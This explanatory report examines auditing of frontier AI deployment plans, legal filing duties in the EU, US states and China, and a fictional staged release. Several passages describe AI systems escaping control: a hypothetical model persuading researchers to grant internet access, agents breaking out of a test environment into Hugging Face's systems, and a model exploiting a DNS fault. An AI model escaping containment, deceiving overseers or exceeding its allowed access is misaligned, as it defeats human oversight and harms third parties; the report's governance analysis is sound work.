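# Auditing deployment plans for frontier AI: contents, review and enforcement

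## What a deployment plan is and why it would be audited

Deploying an AI model means making it available for use. The company chooses who gets access, when, and to which functions. It may open a new model to its own engineers first, then to a few vetted customers, then to everybody. It may let people only send text and read the answers, or it may also let them retrain the model on their own data, connect it to a web browser, or download it. A deployment plan is the document in which the company records these choices before acting on them, along with the safeguards that will apply and what would stop or reverse the release.

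The plans that matter most for safety concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Several laws define these models by the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad range of general tests. It treats a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use, whether inside or outside the company. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model, often before any public release, therefore belongs in a plan too. A company may keep certain dangerous systems for its own staff, or give a few customers a version with fewer guardrails, and people who test only the public product will not see either.

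*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, recommends auditing deployment plans. Apollo Research is a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment (aims that differ from the ones the developers intended). The paper makes the recommendation in one line, and the reasons for it are in its account of how AI systems come to cause harm.

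### Apollo's causal framework

Sharkey and colleagues start from an AI system's effects on the world and work backwards through their causes. The nearest cause is the system's behaviour, meaning what it outputs or does and in what context. Behaviour depends on the system's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access). The capabilities and propensities come from the system's mechanistic structure (the algorithms that training has built inside the neural network), which depends on the learning process and the computing power and data used in it. The earliest causes are people's decisions about how to secure and deploy the system, how to design the training runs, and what institutions and rules all of this happens under.

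The unit in this account is the whole AI system, meaning the model, its standing instructions and any databases it looks things up in. This matters because a model with no hacking skill may gain some if an operator pastes an attack tool's manual into its instructions, so finding that the model alone is harmless does not show that a product built on it is harmless.

A system's affordances determine which of its abilities it can use. Sharkey and colleagues use separate terms for what a system could do in principle, what it can do now, and what it could work its way towards. Suppose a company has trained a language model and keeps it in storage without running it. The model's *absolute capabilities*, everything it could do given any conceivable set of affordances, already include holding a conversation and browsing the web. Its *contextual capabilities*, what it can do right now with the affordances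 it has, include neither. If the company then runs the model and connects it to a chat window, the model can converse but still cannot browse, because it has no internet connection. Giving it a browser adds browsing to its contextual capabilities without changing the model itself.

*Reachable capabilities* are what the system can do now, plus what it could do with further affordances it could obtain in its current situation. In the 2023 example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could use a browser to find an online calculator. Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities.

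A calculator is harmless, but a more capable system could reach other software in the same way, or people willing to help it. Cutting the internet connection does not rule this out. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only outlet is a single terminal where researchers talk to it. If its absolute capabilities are great enough, it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. Such a system has few contextual capabilities but a dangerously large set of reachable ones, which an auditor would miss by listing only the affordances that a plan grants on the first day.

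A deployment decision can therefore make a model more dangerous without changing the model itself, which is the main argument for auditing the plan separately. In the framework, the right amount of auditing increases with a system's absolute capabilities and, independently, with its affordances, and any decision that expands those affordances calls for an audit. Some deployment choices also let customers change the model's absolute capabilities after the developer has finished testing, by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) or replacing its lookup database.

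Another reason to audit deployment plans is that behavioural tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability, but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. Whoever approves a release therefore decides on the system's affordances without fully knowing its capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues want access to widen in stages, starting for instance with trusted evaluation researchers, so that more can be learned about those capabilities while few people have the model. They regard the division between training and deployment as a rough proxy for affordances. For example, a chatbot that learns from live conversations with people can already affect the world during training.

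### Deployment audits and security audits

The framework has five kinds of audit, each aimed at different links in the chain. AI system evaluations test a system's capabilities and propensities. Training design audits examine the data, computing power and methods of a training run. Governance audits look at the institutions that develop, regulate and audit AI. Security audits examine how well an organisation protects its systems from theft, leaks and misuse. Deployment audits examine a proposal to release a particular system in a particular way.

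In Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), the deployment auditor would use the results of the system evaluations to assess the risk of giving each kind of access to each group of people. Access might mean sending the model queries, fine-tuning it, or holding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The groups might be the company's staff, the public, or users in certain countries. The auditor would also consider tools such as internet access, and check the proposal against any regulation that applies.

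Deployment audits and security audits both concern affordances, but Apollo separates them by intention. A deployment audit guards against deliberately giving a system excessive affordances, while a security audit guards against the system getting them by accident or through theft. For example, strangers can run a model on their own machines if a company publishes its weights or if thieves copy them from the company's servers. A deployment audit should consider this risk before the weights are published, whereas the theft is a security failure.

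Deployment audits and security audits overlap in places. Sharkey and colleagues leave open which of the two should check that a company verifies its customers' identities. A deployment plan also depends on security throughout, since its limits on access hold only as long as nobody steals the model. More capable models are more attractive to thieves and, according to Sharkey and colleagues, more likely to be able to copy themselves out. Approving a plan on paper without knowing what the security auditor found therefore provides little assurance.

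Under the framework's recommendations on release, every proposed change in a system's affordances should be audited, with risk assessments, scenario planning and evaluations. Developers should deploy in stages, with a deployment audit before each new stage. Nobody should publish a model's weights without first showing that the risks are sufficiently small. The only recommendation under the heading of deployment design is "Deployment plans should be subject to auditing."

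Sharkey and colleagues did not say what a plan should contain beyond the questions of who, when and what. They did not specify what evidence a company should attach, how an auditor should review the plan, how long that might take, or how safe is safe enough for the next stage to begin. They took no position on who the auditor should be, though they wanted both internal and external auditors to have the power to act at every stage of development. They insisted that worrying test results should trigger enforceable action plans, and saw little purpose in testing otherwise. But Apollo Research conceded in November 2023 that auditors could only make recommendations, which companies were free to ignore.

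Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The framework lists options for a regime that mostly did not exist, and it prioritises safety over cost, political viability and technical obstacles. It also comes from Apollo, which is itself an auditing organisation and acknowledged that auditors may have an incentive to lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation. That is a reason to examine the details of any scheme closely, but it does not weaken the reasoning about affordances.

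### The plan and other safety documents

Some of the safety documents that frontier developers already write can be mistaken for deployment plans. The most general is the safety framework, a company's standing policy, covering all its models, on severe risks such as biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with a published framework in May 2025. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), for example, a framework sets out tiers of risk and describes in broad terms the safeguards that the company would need at each tier. A deployment plan applies such a policy to one release, specifying which safeguards will apply to which users and from what date.

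A system card is a developer's public report on one model. It describes the model's properties and risks, and the tests and safeguards behind its release, but it need not commit the developer to anything about who will get access in the future.

The Model Report, which is part of the same EU Code, comes closer to a deployment plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code send the report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, before they place a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report details how the company identified, analysed and mitigated the large-scale risks that the Act calls systemic. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that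 the Model Report also describes how the company intends the model to behave, including topics on which it should refuse instructions. Like a deployment plan, the Model Report covers a single model and exists before the public release. But it deals mainly with the model's risks, whereas a deployment plan deals mainly with access and how it will widen, narrow or end.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe. The deployment plan describes what the company intends to do with the model, and the safety case argues that this would be safe enough. Neither is much use to an auditor without the other. Affordances change what a system can reach, so an argument that a model is safe in a chat window does not show that the same model is safe with a browser.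 The auditor needs the plan to know which of the two the company intends to release.

### Compliance auditing and risk assessment

An auditor can check whether a deployment plan meets a fixed standard or assess whether it is safe. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the plan, or the company's conduct, with a defined set of requirements and reports whether it meets them. In an open-ended risk assessment, the auditor considers, without a set list of requirements, what could go wrong if the release went ahead, how likely and how serious it would be, and whether that is acceptable.

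A company might plan to offer security firms a model with fewer guardrails. If a rule requires the company to verify each customer's identity, an auditor checking compliance would find out whether it does. An auditor assessing risk would judge whether identity checks are enough to keep the model away from criminals, which they might not be even if the company verifies every customer.

In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues argued that compliance audits, which certify conformity with a standard, were ideal where possible but inappropriate in many areas of AI governance, because the science of AI safety was young and standards were still emerging. They therefore used "auditing" broadly, to include risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities.

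Schuett and colleagues reached a similar view from the regulator's side. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, adapt better but cost more to enforce. Because the risks were poorly understood and evaluation was far from rigorous, they advised governments to begin with principles under close oversight and move towards rules as good practice emerged. They point out that nuclear regulation in the United States went the other way, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later becoming more principle-based. They also thought some AI requirements could be rules straight away, including the categories of information that developers must report about their models. Deployment plans suit this approach, since a regulator could list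 the items every plan must contain long before anyone can write a test for whether a plan is safe.

AI companies have more rules to comply with than they did in 2023, though they wrote many of those rules themselves. Homewood and colleagues proposed that outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which they call a compliance review. They say "review" because the standard is voluntary, whereas "audit", in their usage, usually implies a legal obligation, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. They distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A company that sets its own standard can meet it by setting it low. Signatories of the EU Code have to assess both the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them.

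In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still described a meaningful set of standards, with strong incentives to comply, as something auditing needs. They define a frontier AI audit as verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, combined with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. For a deployment plan, verification and compliance checks can establish that the plan contains the required items and that the company does what it promised, but whether access should widen is for now a judgement about risk.

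### Developer, auditor and regulator

The developer writes the plan. Brundage and colleagues use "developer" to mean a company that trains a frontier model from scratch or significantly extends one, through further training or major new features such as tool use. They exclude firms that only build products on somebody else's model. The developer knows the model best and usually has the most to gain from releasing it soon.

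The auditor who examines the plan may be an employee of the developer or an outsider. A third-party auditor comes from outside both the company and the government. Apollo feared that internal auditors would be too lenient with their colleagues to avoid seeming to slow them down, and that external auditors might depend on a few large developers for their income.

The regulator is the public authority that can demand documents and, where the law allows it, delay or stop a release. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them in detail. If they are right, this favours making the developer propose a plan and defend it.

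The practical work then follows a rough order. A developer has to find out what the law already requires it to file, write the plan, and divide the release into stages. Someone has to choose the reviewers and decide what they may see before the review begins. If the reviewers find something bad, someone has to decide whether the release must wait. Once the model is in use, someone has to check that the company is following its plan, and an authority has to be able to act if it isn't.

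## What developers must already file, and when

The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and China require developers to produce certain documents around a release. No law requires one called a deployment plan, but these documents already contain some of what a plan would. Starting from them saves a company work when it drafts a plan and helps keep the plan consistent with its statutory filings. The two need to agree because in the three American states a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can be unlawful wherever the company makes it.

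### The EU AI Act and the Model Report

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold covers more models than the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, as the legal news site Mondaq points out. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will.

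Under ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign the EU Code meet Article 53's documentation requirements by drawing up documentation on the model, keeping it current and giving relevant information to firms that build products on the model. Companies give the AI Office this documentation only on request. According to CSET, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or recall them began a year later.

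Neither article requires a provider to submit an account of a planned release. The Model Report is close to such an account, but it is required only under the Code, which is voluntary. A provider that has not signed the Code can show by other means that it meets the Act's duties, and does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report.

A company that has signed must justify in its filing its judgement that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and list the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must describe the uses it expects and the versions it will make available. It must also report every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how its testers ran and scored each test and how they tried to draw out the model's full abilities. Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office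 can interpret the results for itself. The European Commission's text also calls for a description of all safety measures and their limitations, the security measures, and any available reports from outside evaluators. A company that used no outside evaluator must justify that. Every company that has signed must also outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

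The deadlines leave the AI Office little time to react. A signatory must settle its safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and give the AI Office access to it within five business days, so the framework should arrive about a week before launch. The Model Report is due by launch. The full report may come up to 15 business days after launch if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim version with its justification for proceeding. The AI Office could therefore receive the evaluation results three weeks after the public starts using the model.

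### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026, and the other two states have largely copied it. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Mondaq reports that a handful of models exceed the training threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

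The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

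California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the reporting requirement.

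The report goes on the company's website, and no agency has to read or approve it. The statute also sets no standard for the work behind the report. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), in its analysis of the bill, described the duty as explaining whether and how a developer assesses and manages these risks.

New York originally went further. The RAISE Act that the Governor signed in December 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Governor signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with the present New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which does not prohibit risky releases.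 As Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, the amendment also replaced the original "safety and security protocol" with a framework similar to California's.

Large developers must still comply with their own frameworks, which is a weaker constraint. Releasing a model above a certain level of risk would break the law only if the company's framework rules out such a release.

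The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its transparency report matches California's, but New York also requires a disclosure statement. Large developers must file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without it. The contents listed in the act cover the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model or its release.

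Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the National Law Review describes many of its substantive duties as beginning in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the 2028 date only for the framework and an annual independent audit. It gives no separate start date for the provisions on transparency reports and internal use, which suggests that they apply from January 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though most will already have one for California.

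### China's assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They set no threshold of computing power. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the provider does this before launch, and the authorities then decide whether the service can open. The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers to test questions and the provider's safeguards. Much of it concerns political and other prohibited content rather than catastrophic risk. The measures do not cover a company that uses a model only internally.

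| Regime | Models covered | Trigger | Contents | Deadline | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models | Placing on the market | Technical documentation | Kept current; AI Office receives it on request | AI Office; firms building on the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic-risk status; serious incidents | Evaluation, risk reduction and security duties; incident reports | Continuing | AI Office |
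| EU Code, Model Report | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Placing on the market; material changes | Justification, evaluations, safeguards, outside reports | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | New or substantially modified model | Release date, uses, restrictions; risk summaries from large developers | Before or at deployment | Public |
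| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | As in California; disclosure statement for operating in the state | As in California; company details | Before or at deployment; statement renewed every two years | Public; Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, framework and audit from 2028 | Above 10²⁶ operations | As in California; disclosure statement for operating in the state | As in California, with summaries in machine-readable form; company details | Before or at deployment; statement renewed yearly | Public; state emergency management agency |
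| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Offering the service | Security assessment and algorithm filing | In practice before launch | Cyberspace Administration |

### What counts as a new filing

In a staged release, developers make many decisions after the first customer gets access. Each law's definition of what triggers a filing determines whether any of those decisions requires a new one.

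Under the California text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. The definition excludes giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording. A company can therefore give a model to a dozen outside testing groups without publishing a transparency report, but must publish one when it gives its first ten paying customers access.

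After that, developers must report again only for a new or "substantially modified" model. The Illinois act doesn't define the term, as Mondaq notes. In all three states, developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, so they largely determine which modifications require another report.

Suppose a company makes a model available to ten vetted banks and, two months later, to the public. On a plain reading, the company owes no new report because the model has not changed, although millions of people can now try to misuse it. Adding a web browser is harder to classify. The statutes' examples of modification are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and "other material modifications" to the model, which suggests that the term covers changes to the trained network rather than to the software around it. The browser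 would probably count only if the company's framework treated it as a substantial change.

Publishing a model's weights is deployment, since anyone can then copy the model. But if the company already sells access to that model, the model is neither new nor modified, so the wording appears to require no second report. Yet once the weights are published, the company can no longer withdraw the model or control how people use it.

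A change in a model's affordances is more likely to require a new filing under the EU Code. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include material changes to the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, such as "access to additional tools", and to its use or the systems that contain it. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market.

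The Code mentions user access as a possible trigger for lighter evaluations, but does not include wider access among its examples of changes that call for a new Model Report. Whether wider access requires an update therefore depends on what the company wrote in its original report. If the company argued that the risks were acceptable because only vetted customers would have the model, opening it to everybody undermines that argument and requires an update. A company that never relied on vetting may not have to update its report. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged, even if it has gained many users.

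Sharkey and colleagues wanted an audit before every expansion of a system's affordances and more auditing for more capable systems, which implies a different trigger for filing. A rule based on their framework might require a new filing whenever a change materially widens what a model can do in the world or who can use it, with a lower threshold for more capable models. For example, giving a model a browser might require a filing only if the model is skilled at hacking. The following table compares this rule with the existing triggers.

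| Change | State laws | EU Code | Capability and affordances together |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, no more capable than the last, with the same access | New report | New Model Report | No filing |
| Retraining that alters what a model tends to do but not what it can do | Only if the company considers it substantial | Update if material | No filing |
| Browser added to a highly capable model | Probably nothing | Update if material | New filing |
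| Access widened from ten customers to the public | Nothing | Depends on the original justification | New filing |
| Weights published for a model already on sale | Probably nothing | Update likely | New filing |
| Highly capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations | Nothing | Nothing, unless the Commission designates it | New filing |

The combined rule catches the changes that matter most to a staged release, but it would be a poor replacement for the existing triggers. It misses the retrained model in the second row, whose new tendencies could be dangerous even without any new ability. It also relies on the company's measurement of capability, and a new model may look no more capable than its predecessor only because the company tested it badly. The laws' "new model" trigger does not depend on that measurement, and an inspector can easily check it. A rule for deployment plans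 could keep that trigger and also require a filing whenever a company adds tools, widens access or publishes weights.

### Internal deployment

Under the laws of the three American states, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. A company that gives a new model only to its own engineers, even thousands of them, therefore does not have to publish a transparency report or tell the public that the model exists.

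Large developers report on the risks of internal use through a separate, confidential channel. Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The New York and Illinois agencies will receive similar summaries. California lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule in writing, but in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to the change.

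This channel suits periodic supervision better than review of a particular decision. A company could start using a model internally the day after filing one summary and use it for three months before filing the next. The duty also covers only assessments that the company has made. Large developers must still describe in their frameworks how they assess and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and how they review risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house. But the statutes do not define "extensively", and they set no deadline for completing an assessment before the first internal use.

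Under EU law, most duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. A recital to the AI Act, which is a non-binding guide to interpretation, excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear how this exclusion applies to a model that writes much of the code in a company's commercial products.

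Signatories of the Code also commit to assessing systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, with lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose. But they don't have to finish the full assessment and the Model Report until the model goes on the market. Before then, the AI Office may know about an internal model only from the company's notification and from the plans for further development in an earlier model's report.

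### The Hugging Face incident

AI systems can cause security breaches before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents escaped their test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German report that draws partly on Euronews, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

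In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write that the outside investigation at OpenAI was limited to three researchers, six days and seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues also write that the breach did not have to be reported under California's SB 53, because the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents".

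The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. This third kind covers conduct such as a cyberattack without human oversight, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggests that the breach came near it.

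The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than Goyal and colleagues' summary, which limits the category to behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing for hacking, and such a test is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the company running it. To bring the breach within the statute, a regulator would have had to argue that the exclusion did not apply. The regulator would then have had to show both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased, since escaping from a test environment does not by itself prove either.

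New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their laws would probably not have required a report either. The breach might have appeared later in the quarterly summaries, if OpenAI had assessed it as a catastrophic risk from internal use and if a test counts as use.

In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, outside evaluations and model monitoring. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, so experts doubted that it covered these incidents. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and this affected the EU market.

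The experts' reading fits the text of the Act more naturally. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial that someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to run one. The Commission can answer that the exclusion is meant to protect research that stays in the laboratory, and that it makes little sense to extend it to an attack on another company's live systems. The Code gives this argument some support. Its signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and these include serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody gets hurt. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's scope. According to Hardwareluxx, the Commission had only requested information and had not found any breach of the Act.

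### What the law leaves out of a deployment plan

A company that meets all these duties will have written much of a deployment plan. It will have stated the model's intended uses, general restrictions and release date, and summarised its assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. If it has signed the EU Code, it will also have detailed its safeguards, described the versions it will offer, and stated the conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

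None of these laws requires the company to describe its release in stages. The American transparency reports have room for a single release date and general restrictions, so they need not show that vetted banks get access two months before the public. The laws also don't require the company to state a limit on the number of users at each stage, the evidence it will collect before widening access, or the name of the person who decides. The Model Report's list of failing conditions comes closest to a stopping rule, but when one of them occurs, the Code calls for a new assessment and an updated report, not a planned and rehearsed withdrawal.

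None of the Western regimes requires developers to describe a particular release early enough for outsiders to respond. California allows developers to publish the report on launch day, and the EU Code may allow a full report three weeks after launch. China's procedure takes place before launch, but much of it concerns the output a service might give the public, and it does not cover internal use.

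New York could close some of these gaps without a new statute. The amended RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include "sharing plans and protocols" and sending frameworks directly to the office. This power might allow a rule requiring large developers to submit their planned stages of access, though a developer could object that the legislature recently removed the act's one direct limit on releases.

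## What the plan should contain

No law lists what a deployment plan must contain, so a regulator or company that wanted such a list would have to write it. An auditor needs to know which model the company will release, its settings and functions, and who will have access to it. The plan should also describe the harms the company considered, its test results, its safeguards and how well they work, the stages of the release, the monitoring, and how the company would withdraw the model. It should name the person who approves the release.

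How the company words each entry matters as much as what the plan covers. An entry is checkable if someone with the right access could find out that it is false. "We will release the model gradually to trusted partners with robust safeguards" commits a company to almost nothing, because nearly any release would fit it. "We will give 40 organisations access for six weeks" is checkable, because an auditor can count the organisations and the weeks.

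### The example release

In the example release, a fictional developer has built an agent model. Tests show that it is good enough at hacking to be dangerous. The developer wants to sell it anyway, since the same ability helps security teams find weaknesses in their own systems, and writes this plan:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | One fixed version of the agent, with its standing instructions and settings attached |
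| Users | Stage 0: 500 staff. Stage 1: 40 vetted organisations. Stage 2: paying customers. Stage 3: general availability |
| Functions | Stage 0: no internet access. Stage 2: no open web access. The developer never releases the weights |
| Harms considered | Customers using the agent for cyberattacks; the agent attacking systems on its own |
| Test results | Dangerous hacking ability; full results attached |
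| Safeguards | A misuse filter that catches 98% of harmful test requests |
| Stages | Stage 1 lasts six weeks and stage 2 lasts four weeks |
| Monitoring | The developer keeps logs for 30 days |
| Rollback | The developer can withdraw the agent within four hours |
| Approval | The chief technology officer approves each stage |

If nothing delays the release, anybody can use the agent ten weeks after the first outside customer gets it. The plan makes several promises an auditor could test, but it has gaps a reviewer should ask the developer to fill.

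### The model and its settings

To be checkable, the plan should identify the exact version of the model, for instance by a cryptographic hash (a short code, computed from the file of weights, that changes if the file does). If the plan says only "our latest agent model", the company can change the model afterwards without contradicting the plan. The company should also attach the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), any databases the model consults, the software that lets it act as an agent, and settings such as how long it may work on a problem.

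These details belong in the plan because they affect what the model can do. Sharkey and colleagues point out that models answer questions better when the prompt includes worked examples or has them reason step by step, and that linking several models together also changes their capabilities. They think a new system prompt for a model already in use could change its capabilities enough to justify another audit.

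Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Applying that rule requires knowing which version the auditor examined. But developers update their models often, and staff would soon ignore a plan that required a new review after every small correction. Developers can avoid this by listing in advance the changes they may make without a review, such as a fix to the billing software, and treating any retraining as a new version.

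### Users and functions

The plan should name the organisations that will get the model, because "trusted partners" is too vague to check. For each one, it should give the reason for access and say who confirmed the organisation's identity and how. It should also limit the number of accounts, since the 40 organisations in the example plan could give the agent to 40 security specialists or, if they are large banks, to hundreds of thousands of employees. The developer cannot name everybody in stages 2 and 3, but it can state what customers must prove before they get access. It should also say whether the 500 staff in stage 0 include contractors.

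The entry on functions should list what the agent may do at each stage and forbid everything else. If it says "the agent may run code in an isolated machine and read files that the customer uploads", an auditor can test the limit by trying to make the agent send an email, whereas "limited tool use" is too vague to test. The list should also say whether the model keeps learning while people use it, which Sharkey and colleagues list as one of the things that determine a system's affordances.

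The example plan does not mention fine-tuning, which customers might use to stop the agent from refusing harmful requests. It also does not specify whether the 40 organisations can connect the agent to the internet. "No open web access" in stage 2 might mean no connection at all or a connection only to approved sites, and an agent could do far more with the second.

A developer that promises a model will have no internet access should explain how it enforces this. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, a model that OpenAI was training got limited internet access on September 20, 2026, by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

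OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the barriers around models in training. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate it from the computer it runs on, and network boundaries cut the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. For stage 0, the example developer could describe its own barriers the same way and add who last attacked them and what got through.

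### Harms and test results

A useful entry describes who might do what with the model, and how much the model would help. An entry that lists only "cyber risks" is too vague to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' safety frameworks by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes OpenAI's definition of a High capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers can design an experiment from this definition because it specifies the person, the task and the baseline. The example developer might write that a criminal group without specialist hackers uses the agent to shut down a hospital's network.

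The developer should also state how severe a harm must be for the plan to cover it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both figures are far above California's thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI says its safety work also addresses lesser harms, but a plan that used only the framework's definition could leave out an attack on hospitals that killed 100 people.

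To make test results checkable, the plan should list each test, the version and settings tested, the tools the model had, the number of attempts, who ran the test and the score, including unfavourable scores. A statement such as "extensive testing found the risk to be low" is too vague to check. The effort behind a test also matters, because a low score may just mean that the testers gave up early. METR found that only seven of the 12 frameworks included intentions to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluations.

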